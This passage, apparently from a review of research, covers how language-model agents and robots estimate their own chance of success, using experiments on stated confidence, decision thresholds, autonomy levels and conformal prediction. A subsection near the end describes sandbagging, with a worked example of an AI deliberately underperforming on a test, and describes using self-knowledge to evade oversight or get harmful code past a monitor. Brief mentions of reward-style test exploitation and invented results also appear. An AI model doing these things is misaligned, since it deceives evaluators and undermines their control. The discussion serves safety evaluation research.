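A learned predictor can also be combined with a familiarity check. Cao and colleagues' predictor already measures how far the current moment is from its closest past examples, but it uses these distances only to weight the examples. If even the closest example is far away, the system could warn that it has no similar past examples instead of giving a chance of success. With the damaged wheel, that warning might have replaced a confident wrong forecast.

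## What language-model agents say about their own chances

Every predictor in the previous section needed recorded outcomes to learn from. A user can get an estimate from a language model without such records by asking for one, and the same short prompt works for a programming problem, a web search or a household chore.

### Asking for a percentage

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked at three points:

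- **Before the task**, the prompt showed the model a programming problem, told it not to solve the problem yet, and asked for the chance that it would succeed in a single attempt. The prompt also warned that a failure after a confident prediction would be very costly.
- **During the task**, a message after every action gave the number of actions used so far. It asked for the chance of finishing successfully with the rest.
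- **After the task**, a last message asked for the chance that the submitted work was correct.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked each model about each task five times and averaged the answers, because the models' output was partly random.

The percentage a language model states as its chance of success differs from its certainty about the next word. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If a program could sensibly begin in five ways, each first word may get only 20%, although all five programs would work. The model can also give 99% to each closing bracket of a program that does the wrong thing. It generates the stated percentage as text too, writing "80%" when "80" is a likely next token, and that number need not match the probabilities of the words in its answer.

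*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the percentages agents stated with measures based on token probabilities. The agents searched the web to answer hard questions, and the tests covered five models and three sets of questions. At the end of an attempt, the stated percentage had an average AUROC of 0.85, while the best of four token-based measures averaged about 0.70. This ordering does not hold everywhere, since a token-based measure did about as well as trained estimates in Hathidara's household and shopping tasks.

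A third approach is to observe what a model does instead of asking it for a number. In the game described in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it would get wrong. Most of the 11 models did this better than chance, but the correlation between their choices and their knowledge never exceeded 0.32. Some of that correlation may come from surface cues such as the length of the question.

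### Nine paid contracts

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the problem before giving its estimate. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, which means their estimates were somewhat better than chance at separating the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at this separation, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

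In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor who could accept or decline nine contracts in turn, each for one Python task. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Earlier contracts stayed in the model's input, along with the results of those it had accepted.

To build the contracts, Barkan and colleagues found 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. Nine contracts, each either solvable or not, allow $2^9=512$ sequences, and the researchers used each sequence once. Half the contracts at every position were therefore solvable. They adapted the tasks slightly for two models released later. If a model accepts a share $a_S$ of the solvable contracts and $a_U$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

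$$\mathbb{E}[\text{profit}]=\tfrac12\,(a_S-a_U)$$

Accepting every contract, or a random half of them, earns nothing on average. A model that judged every contract correctly would earn $0.50 per contract, and one that accepted 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones would earn $0.20.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts as it gained experience, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. Its profits rose even though its AUROC did not, because it could already rank the contracts to some extent and began to decline those it thought it was less likely to complete. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero.

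No model fully corrected its overconfidence. After eight contracts, the average estimates were still above 50%, although the instructions said that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence. When a model declined a contract, it never learned whether it would have succeeded. In practice, feedback can also be wrong. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that models could accurately report performance figures they were given but struggled to assess themselves reliably from experience with noisy feedback.

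The models' choices were roughly consistent with their stated chances of success. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best separated the estimates for accepted contracts from those for declined ones. Nearly all decisions fell on the expected side of the cut-off. The cut-offs imply that the models were risk-averse, since a contractor who cares only about average profit would accept anything above 50%. A model with a cut-off of 70% treats another dollar of profit as worth only 43% as much as avoiding a dollar of loss (0.3/0.7). This caution explains how a modest fall in the estimates could lead a model to decline many more contracts.

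Barkan and colleagues take the fit as evidence that stated percentages reflect the confidence behind a model's decisions. But the models had to write the percentage immediately before the decision, so they may have written a decision that matched the number. The teammate game avoids this problem because models are never asked for a number.

The contract experiment also can't show whether a model knows its own abilities or only knows which tasks are hard. All the models had solved the solvable tasks and failed the others, so a model could choose well with just a good general sense of difficulty. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested this distinction on other kinds of behaviour, including flattering the user and exploiting flaws in a test's scoring. Leading models' predictions matched the behaviour of smaller models about as well as they matched the leading models' own behaviour.

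### Estimates during and after software repairs

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in existing software, though a technical fault limited them to 499. Ten models were tested. Each could make up to 70 tool calls per repair, such as running a command or a piece of Python code, and gave a new estimate of its chance of success after every call.

Most models' estimates did not improve as the models learned more about the problem, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than after the first tool call.

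The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, then fell below its starting level. Their estimates climbed quickly for repairs that eventually succeeded, which separated these from the failures. Estimates for the failing repairs then climbed slowly, and the gap shrank. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 harder repairs, which required changes to 107 lines in four files on average. The agent that did the repair did not assess itself. A second agent running on the same model gave the estimate, and it could read the files but not run tests. For the last assessment in the table, the prompt told it to look for bugs first:

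| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the repair | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the repair | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the repair | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the repair | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
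| Brier score after the repair | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

All these Brier scores are worse than the 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 that the models would have scored by always forecasting their actual success rates, although nobody knows those rates before collecting some results. Agreement between the models did not make their forecasts reliable either. Before the repair, all three models' forecasts were on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

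Seeing the finished repair did not improve the ranking. In one case, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because the repair required the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a plausible-looking repair, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a tidy solution draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. With only 100 tasks, however, the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the repair and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, so the drop could be due to chance.

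They also asked for estimates when a repair was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. The average for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, below its actual success rate. The lower estimates did not help identify failures, since they fell more on successful repairs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points), and the AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. GPT's estimates also fell without any gain in AUROC. Only Gemini's AUROC improved, from 0.49 to 0.64.

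Opus's estimates fell, while those of the Sonnet models rose. One possible reason is that Opus was reading an unfinished record of another agent's work, with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion, whereas the Sonnet models were assessing their own repairs as they worked.

Li, Yu and colleagues found that in web research, agents' stated percentages distinguished success from failure much better at the end of an attempt than during it. The average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 when the attempt was 90% complete, then rose to 0.85 at the end. They attribute this to research agents often abandoning one line of search for another. In one example, an agent was looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador, and its estimate fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. The fourth search combined two of the clues and led to the right person, and the agent finished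 at 95%. Its early percentages referred to searches it had since dropped.

On command-line tasks, where agents change course less often, the AUROC halfway through was already 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Commands can alter files permanently, so an early mistake is harder to recover from.

The AUROC of 0.85 for finished research is far higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 for finished repairs. The research agents had done the work themselves and could check a candidate answer against the clues, while the repair reviewers could not run the code. Li, Yu and colleagues also pooled eight attempts at every question, so recognising which questions were hard would have raised the figure. The research agents' estimates ranked attempts well but were poorly calibrated. Halfway through, the average estimate was 77%, while the actual success rate was 31%. At the end, the average estimate was still 65%.

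### Asking for bugs, and providing a way to check

Looking for bugs made all three models tested by Kaddour and colleagues less overconfident. In one repair to a library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer judged a one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information and gave the repair a 25% chance, and the repair did fail. Among all failed repairs, the share given at least a 70% chance of working fell from 72% under ordinary review to 45% under bug-hunting review. Searching for bugs raised the cost per repair from $0.23 to $0.52.

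The prompt could lower the average estimate by making the reviewer better at spotting failures or by making it more pessimistic about all repairs. If it spots failures better, its estimates should fall more for bad repairs than for good ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT's fell by 12 and 11 points, so the prompt only made it more pessimistic overall.

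Simple recalibration can also shift estimates up or down, and for GPT it reduced calibration error more than asking the reviewer to look for bugs. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a standard correction curve to the ordinary reviewer's estimates, which cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But recalibration did not help the estimates separate successes from failures (the AUROC stayed at 0.58), and a constant estimate of 35% would have had no calibration error. Unlike the bug-finding prompt, recalibration also requires past results from similar tasks.

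Giving an agent a way to check its work may be more effective than telling it to check. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents find and run published scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies, and predict their own scores. The predictions were too high on average. Instructions to verify the work hardly changed what the agents did. They compared the answer with reference data in 22% of runs when the prompt told them not to submit without convincing evidence, and in 19% when it gave no instruction to verify. In most runs, they checked only the format.

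The researchers then added a tool that scored the agent's answer against the correct one. Checks against reference data roughly tripled, and the errors in the predicted scores fell sharply. This setup is a best case because real users rarely have the correct answer. A set of examples with known answers could serve as a weaker check. More detailed task instructions also reduced overconfidence.

On one task, the agents made the opposite mistake. They had to answer 152 astronomy questions and could use a specialist model. Their own language models could answer about 97% of the questions correctly without help, while the specialist could answer only 67%. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that the agents may have assumed a specialist must be better, or may never have tested their own answers.

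### Small models and harder tasks

Overconfidence also differs with the model and the difficulty of the tasks. Suvarna and colleagues compared GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, with two models of 9 billion that can run on a consumer device. One of these, Tmax-9B, is a version of the other, Qwen3.5-9B, with further training for terminal work. All three gave their estimates from the task description alone, before two sets of terminal tasks:

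| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, easier set | 72.8% | 55.1% | 42.0% |
| Overconfidence, easier set | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Success rate, harder set | 62.3% | 31.5% | 21.6% |
| Overconfidence, harder set | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

All three models lowered their estimates for the harder set, so the estimates partly reflected the added difficulty. But the models' success rates fell 2 to 3 points more than their estimates did.

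The large model's advantage comes partly from its higher success rate, which leaves less room for overconfidence. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 would be overconfident by 27 points if it always estimated a 100% chance of success, and Tmax-9B would be overconfident by 45. Each model's actual overconfidence was about half its maximum. Qwen3.5-9B's was about two thirds, even though it is the same size as Tmax-9B, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

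A model's error on a single task can also be much larger than its average overconfidence. Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of success at 88% on a task that it failed in all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 gave the same estimate and succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%). Qwen3.5-9B's estimate was closer on another task, where it gave 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

Suvarna and colleagues report no AUROC for these estimates, but they tested how well the models rank finished attempts. Each model read the records of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task and picked the one it rated most likely to have succeeded. On the easier set, a random choice would be right 42% of the time. A perfect judge would be right 85% of the time, because some tasks had no successful attempt. Qwen3.5-9B picked a success 54% of the time and GLM-5.2 65%. Recognising hard tasks cannot help here, because each comparison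 covers only one task. GLM-5.2 could therefore tell to some extent whether a particular attempt had worked.

### Household robots whose actions fail

Terminal commands usually report an error when they fail, but a robot may have to notice for itself that it has dropped something. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models that controlled a character in simulated homes. The 100 tasks ranged from waving to combinations such as eating bread and then lying down. Each round, the model received a camera image and a text description of the visible objects, and chose one action.

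The researchers also made some actions fail. A door might not respond, the character might stop short of its destination, or a held object might drop to the floor. No error message appeared, but the next image and text usually showed the change. About half of the 800 runs contained at least one such failure.

The models reported which requirements they had already met, whether their last action had made progress or undone something, and which requirements they would meet by the end. They also rated their confidence that each report was correct, so a model that correctly predicts its own failure should give a high number. A report about requirements counted as correct only if it matched the simulator's record exactly.

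The models generally began by predicting near-complete success, then lowered their predictions toward the true result as they worked. All eight estimated their results more accurately after the task than before it, but they still generally overestimated what they had achieved.

By contrast, the models overestimated their current progress more late in a task than earlier. Their late estimates were 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points too high. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that progress is easy to judge at the start, when "nothing is done yet" is usually correct, but harder to judge later, when the model has to check whether each new action worked and whether the earlier results still hold.

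Many mistakes came from counting an action as progress without checking its effect. One model had to eat bread but picked up and ate an aubergine, reporting progress after each action with at least 96% confidence. Another dropped its bread and inferred from its empty hand that it had finished eating, although the bread was visible on the floor. Such errors also affected the forecasts. When a model falsely reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, the predicted completion rose by an average of 31 points and the forecasts' accuracy fell by 27.

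In each round, the models listed the requirements they expected to meet. They changed this list from one round to the next only 12.5% of the time. When they kept it, it included every requirement in 91% of cases. When they changed it, the new list was usually more accurate, by 36 to 59 points depending on the model.

The confidence numbers still helped to separate correct judgements from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87 for forecasts before the task and 0.69 to 0.86 for judgements after it. These figures are not comparable with the AUROCs for software repairs, which measure how well confidence separates successful tasks from failed ones.

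Recalibration reduced the calibration error for every model and every type of report. For DeepSeek's forecasts before the task, it fell from 0.55 to 0.13. Gemini's reports on the effect of its last action had the lowest error, 0.0003. After recalibration, these reports all had nearly the same confidence, and their AUROC was only 0.53. Like the constant forecast of 50% in the first section, they are well calibrated but of little use for ranking cases by likelihood.

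### Difficult tasks and unfamiliar ones

Most of these experiments varied how difficult the tasks were, not how unfamiliar:

| Study | Tasks | Newest models | Unfamiliar by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | Python problems and software repairs | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nothing |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Harder software repairs | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing |
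| Suvarna and colleagues | Terminal tasks | GLM-5.2 | Nothing |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Simulated household chores | GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Actions that fail or come undone |

A task's difficulty doesn't show how unfamiliar it is. A program can be hard to repair even if the model has seen thousands of similar ones, and a chore can be easy even in an unfamiliar room. Public test problems may also have been in the models' training data, and none of the four studies measured how far a task was from that data. A direct test would compare familiar and unfamiliar tasks with the same success rate to see whether models are more overconfident on the unfamiliar ones.

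The household experiment comes closest to testing unfamiliar situations, because actions there had unintended effects. But the researchers chose 17 kinds of disturbance that agents could usually see and recover from. The main results also combine runs with and without disturbances, so they do not show how much of the overestimation the disturbances caused.

In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) made ordinary terminal tasks impossible to complete, for example by asking for eleven lost records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but in only 26 did it also stop, give the correct reason and avoid inventing a result. The test measures whether an agent can recognize an impossible task, not whether it can estimate its own ability on a possible one. Obstacles that appeared only during the work were the hardest. In a separate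 test on customer-service tasks, the agent responded correctly to none of 11 such obstacles, even after the researchers had tuned the software around the model on other tasks.

Barkan and colleagues, like Kaddour and colleagues, tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages in both studies are a poor guide to current agents. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested eight much newer models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found all of them overconfident. But several of the eight are the smaller and cheaper models in their families, and the tasks have little in common with software repairs. The comparison shows that overconfidence has persisted, but not whether it is decreasing.

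### When accurate self-knowledge is a danger

Overconfidence makes agents less useful, and Hathidara found that training can reduce it. Barkan and colleagues point out that reducing it would also carry risks. For example, a failed cyberattack can alert the defenders, so an agent that could predict which actions would fail, and avoid them, would be more useful to an attacker. The same ability would help an AI system trying to evade human oversight or acquire resources, since a failed attempt could expose it.

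Accurate estimates of its own ability would also make it easier for a model to hide that ability by deliberately underperforming on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions, estimates that it can answer 80, and aims for a score of 40. It tries to answer 40 of those 80 correctly and gets the rest wrong on purpose. If the 80 include all 60 it can answer, it scores about 30, while a well-calibrated model would score close to 40. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to miss their targets by enough for evaluators to detect.

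The researchers conclude that models' poor self-knowledge currently limits several of these risks, but that calibration could improve quickly and evaluators should keep measuring it. They propose testing how reliably a model can estimate its chances of success when it tries to get harmful code past a monitor.

Overconfidence is probably a weaker barrier to misuse than to a model acting on its own, because an attacker who keeps a record of an agent's attempts can recalibrate its estimates, as Kaddour and colleagues did for GPT-5.2-Codex. Recalibration does not improve ranking, so an agent that cannot tell its likely failures from its likely successes would remain hard to use selectively. Better ranking may not always be necessary, though, since several models in the contract experiment went from no profit to a clear one with almost no improvement in ranking, mainly by accepting fewer contracts.

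## Turning the estimate into a decision

As the contract experiment showed, the rule for acting on an estimate can matter as much as the estimate. To set such a rule, someone has to decide how much a success is worth and how bad a failure would be.

### The threshold for an attempt

Suppose a system can either attempt a task or decline it at no cost. A success brings a gain of $B$, a failure brings a loss of $C$, and the chance of success is $p$. The expected result of an attempt is

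$$pB-(1-p)C$$

Declining gives 0, so the system should attempt the task only if this expression is positive, which means

$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

When a failure costs as much as a success brings in, the threshold is 0.5. With $B=1$ and $C=9$, it is 0.9.

An agent that states a 0.92 chance of success is just above the threshold of 0.9. If that estimate is right, its expected gain from attempting the task is 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.20. If its true chance is 0.6, the expected result is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9, a loss of 3.0. An agent that states 0.6 when its true chance is 0.92 declines the task and misses an expected gain of only 0.20. Underestimating forgoes at most $B$ per task, while overestimating can lose up to $C$, so overconfidence does the most damage when the loss from failure is large.

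### Asking, looking, slowing down and stopping

Most systems have more than two choices. The same method still works: calculate the expected result of each choice, including its own cost, and take the highest. In this example the chance of success is 0.85, with $B=1$ and $C=9$ as before:

| Choice | Assumption | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the task | None | −0.50 |
| Decline | Costs nothing | 0 |
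| Attempt it slowly | Gain falls to 0.8 and loss to 3 | 0.23 |
| Ask a person | Costs 0.3, and the person is always right | 0.70 |
| Look more closely first | Costs 0.1 and shows whether an attempt would succeed | 0.75 |

Having someone to ask raises the threshold for acting alone. When the system can ask the person in the table, it should act alone only if its chance of success is above 0.97. If that person is right only 95% of the time, asking has an expected value of just 0.20, and the threshold falls to 0.92.

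A closer look is worthwhile only if it could change the system's choice. If the only alternative is to decline, and the look could move the estimate to 0.82 or 0.88 but no further, the system would decline either way. A closer look also can't help when the outcome is random, like the gang's nightly choice of road.

Slowing down lowers the threshold, here to 0.79, because failure does less harm. It also limits the damage from a bad estimate, which makes it a good choice in unfamiliar situations. If the true chance of success is 0.6, the slow attempt loses 0.72 on average, compared with 3.0 for the ordinary one.

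Stopping may itself be dangerous once a task is under way. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that pulls into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. The vehicle behind it may then fill the gap, so the car can't reverse or safely wait where it is. If stopping there has a value of −5, carrying on is better whenever the chance of success is above 0.4. A car with a 0.5 chance of success shouldn't pull out, but if it already has, it should keep going.

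The estimate is most useful early, while the system can still easily get out of the situation. Handing over to a person also requires advance warning, so the 2021 TNO system forecast its competence two seconds ahead.

### Declining the least certain tasks

Selective prediction means acting only on the cases with the highest estimates and declining the rest. For any threshold $t$, an evaluator can calculate the share of tasks the system attempts and the error rate on those tasks:

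$$\text{share}(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i}\mathbf 1[p_i\ge t],\qquad \text{error}(t)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1[p_i\ge t]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[p_i\ge t]}$$

Plotting the error rate on attempted tasks against the share of tasks attempted, for every threshold, gives a curve. At the right end, the system attempts every task, so the error rate equals its overall failure rate. If the estimates rank the tasks well, the curve is much lower on the left, where the system attempts only the tasks it rates safest.

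The three example predictors from the first section show how the error rate can change when a system attempts only the tasks it rates highest. Each predictor is given the same number of tasks, ten, of which five end in failure. The one that gives 80% or 20% has an error rate of 20% on its higher-rated half, and the one that ranks perfectly has an error rate of 0% on its higher-rated half. The constant forecast can't pick out a safer half, so its expected error rate stays at 50% however few tasks it attempts.

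In practice, a system may have to decline many tasks to lower its failure rate. If Zhu and colleagues' robot had declined every run that set off the familiarity alarm, its failure rate would have fallen from 46% to 21%, but it would have attempted only 15% of the runs.

As with AUROC, only the order of the estimates matters, so an engineer can choose a threshold from the curve even if the system is overconfident. But the curve reflects only the tasks used to draw it, so the same threshold may let through many more errors on unfamiliar tasks.

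People can use the same ranking to decide which of a robot's reports to check. In the household experiment, Yang and colleagues measured how well confidence separated right from wrong reports within a single run. Across models, the AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.95 for reports of current progress and from 0.50 to 0.82 for reports on the effect of the last action. With the weakest model for reports on the last action, checking the least confident ones would work no better than checking at random.

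### Learning how much autonomy to use

A fixed threshold gives the system a choice between acting and not acting. The competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues choose among four levels of autonomy for every action:

- **No autonomy:** a person carries out the action.
- **Verified autonomy:** the system asks for approval before it acts.
- **Supervised autonomy:** the system acts while a person watches and can override it.
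- **Unsupervised autonomy:** the system acts with nobody involved.

The system plans with a model of its task, much like the delivery truck's, but each step of the plan specifies both an action and a level. It chooses the plan that it expects to take the least time or distance and human effort combined. To do this, it needs to know how likely each human response is, which it learns from past approvals, refusals and overrides.

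Suppose asking for approval at a road crossing carries a penalty of 2, while crossing under supervision carries a penalty of 1, plus 10 if the supervisor has to override the robot. Supervision has the lower expected penalty if the chance of an override is below 10%. A robot that needed one override in its last five crossings should go back to asking for approval, and one that needed one in its last fifty should continue under supervision.

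Learning by trial and error which level of autonomy to use could be dangerous, so the system must get a person's permission before it tries a level it has not been allowed to use. Basich and colleagues recommend stricter initial limits where failure would cause serious harm, such as near pedestrians or in poor visibility.

One definition of competence, unlike most in the field, is the most efficient level of autonomy given how the person will respond, so it depends on both the person and the machine. A robot that could do the task well still has low competence in this sense if its supervisor underrates it and keeps refusing permission.

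In one simulation, a robot delivered packages across a campus with busy crossings and doors of several colours. It had to learn from feedback which doors it could open in each building. On its first trip, it asked for approval for 46% of its actions. By the 150th trip, after about 275 pieces of feedback, it did 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. When the start and destination changed on every trip, it took about 450 trips and 375 pieces of feedback to choose the most efficient level of supervision almost everywhere on the map.

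These results measure whether the robot learned the optimal level, not whether it had fewer accidents. They also depend on the supervisor being consistent. If the supervisor approves push doors but refuses pull doors, a robot that can't tell them apart will find the decisions inconsistent and learn to rely on help at both.

*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) lets the robot distinguish situations more finely when its current description can't account for the feedback. The robot doesn't need to understand the reason for a restriction. For example, a supervisor can stop it from crossing an icy pavement even if its sensors can't detect the ice.

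A new situation comes with no feedback, so the system must rely on its initial limits or on feedback from situations it treats as similar. In Basich and colleagues' simulations of the car passing an obstacle, approval to edge out when an oncoming vehicle was at one distance did not count as evidence for any other distance. This is safer, but the car has to ask for approval more often.

### Asking when several actions remain plausible

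An instruction can be unclear even in a familiar kitchen. If there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, "place the bowl in the microwave" leaves two possible actions, and one of them could start a fire. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, designed a system called KnowNo to make a robot ask in such cases. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one:

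1. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each option a probability, which may be badly calibrated.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The program sets the cut-off from $n$ calibration cases in which people have marked the right option. It sorts the probabilities that the model gave to the right options from highest to lowest and, for an allowed error rate of $\epsilon$, uses the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$.

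Suppose the model gave the right options in nine cases probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. For an error rate of 20%, the cut-off is the eighth of these, 0.30. If the model now gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl is above the cut-off, so the robot uses it without asking.

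The guarantee is that

$$P(\text{right option is in the set})\ge 1-\epsilon$$

If the new case comes from the same source as the nine calibration cases, its right option is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The set leaves it out only if it takes one of the last two places, a 20% chance. This argument doesn't require accurate probabilities. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which strongly favoured the options in certain positions, the system still met its target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

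They tested KnowNo with 400 calibration examples on two real robots. One arm sorted toy food by a person's preferences, and a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen:

| | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, with KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, without help | None | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, with KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
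| Kitchen, without help | None | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The plans met both targets, but the robots needed a lot of help. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, a kind of failure the guarantee doesn't cover. An earlier planner, SayCan, took this into account by combining the language model's score for each action with a learned estimate of whether the robot could perform that action in its current surroundings (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026).

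The guarantee also covers trials in which the robot asks for help, so it doesn't limit how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone in 33% of trials, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If every wrong plan came from a trial in which the robot acted alone, it was wrong in about 39% of those trials.

The guarantee is also an average over situations. If ordinary cases make up 90% of the total and the set contains the right option in 95% of them, the robot meets a target of 85% even if the set never contains the right option in the other 10%. The error rate also counts all mistakes equally, although putting a metal bowl in a microwave is much worse than putting a cup in the wrong drawer. Someone still has to choose $\epsilon$ by weighing the harm from failures against the burden of asking for help.

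*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses plans that a robot can't carry out. The program samples ten movements from the robot's control model, predicts the result of each with a learned simulator, and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then chooses among them or selects "none of the above". If several results remain plausible, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to guide its arm and learns from the correction.

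This separates an unclear instruction from a lack of ability, which call for different kinds of help. On a real robot that put a cup in a bin, people intervened in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement among networks triggered the request. Yuan and colleagues counted a spoken question as one step of intervention. Asking questions also raised the success rate on unclear instructions by 15 percentage points, but that is only three more successes in 20 trials. The guarantee also depends on the simulator, because a wrong prediction gives the model a wrong description to choose from.

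### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An unfamiliar situation can break this assumption. Suppose the robot moves to a home with unusual utensils, where the model usually gives the right option a probability of only 0.2. The cut-off of 0.30 will then exclude the right option most of the time. The set may contain only a wrong option, and the robot will act on it without asking.

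How much the guarantee weakens depends on how much the model's errors change, not on how strange the situation looks. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that a robot that starts further from obstacles than it did in calibration may make much the same errors, so the guarantee would barely weaken. The loss can't exceed the total variation distance between the old and new error distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. With a distance of 0.24, a 90% guarantee could fall as low as 66%.

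In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) measured such losses for two simulated cars. They predicted how safely each car would clear nearby obstacles and gave a range around each prediction that should have contained the actual value 90% of the time. For one car, the range contained it 92% of the time in familiar conditions, 88% with five sensor beams missing and 72% with the most sensor noise. The distance between the errors in the noisy case and those in calibration was about 0.24. For the other car, which had to avoid moving obstacles, the range contained the actual value 83% of the time in familiar conditions and 64% with five obstacles. This car's range fell short even in familiar conditions because successive moments of one drive are not independent.

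One remedy is to widen the range in advance. If the distance between the old and new conditions is at most $r$, robust conformal prediction adds a margin to the ordinary cut-off $C$ (here a limit on the size of the error):

$$C_{\text{robust}}=C+\Delta(r)$$

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a controller with a safety override that takes over if the worst outcome within the wider range would break a safety rule.

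It is hard to choose $r$ for conditions nobody has seen. Lin and colleagues found that in every setting, even the familiar ones, the actual distances were larger than the method allowed for. Its ranges contained the actual value only 36% to 52% of the time. The large distances explain why the guarantee no longer held, but not why the method did worse than the ordinary one, since allowing for changed conditions should make the ranges wider.

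In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the margin small by matching the calibration data to the current conditions. Their system measures a feature of the surroundings, such as traffic density. A generative model then produces artificial prediction errors for that value, and the system calibrates on these and adds a margin for the generative model's mistakes.

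In their test, a simulated vehicle had to avoid two others in a corridor, and the system measured how fast the others moved sideways. They trained the generative model on five versions of the traffic and tested it on those and five more. With the margin, the predictions met the 90% target in all ten versions and the vehicle almost never collided. Without the margin, the vehicle still had collisions when it planned its whole route at the start. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where the predictions were poor.

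This is good evidence for changes along a scale that the designers chose and could measure, but most of the new versions fell between the ones used for training. Measuring traffic density would not warn a vehicle that a row of cones had closed the lane.

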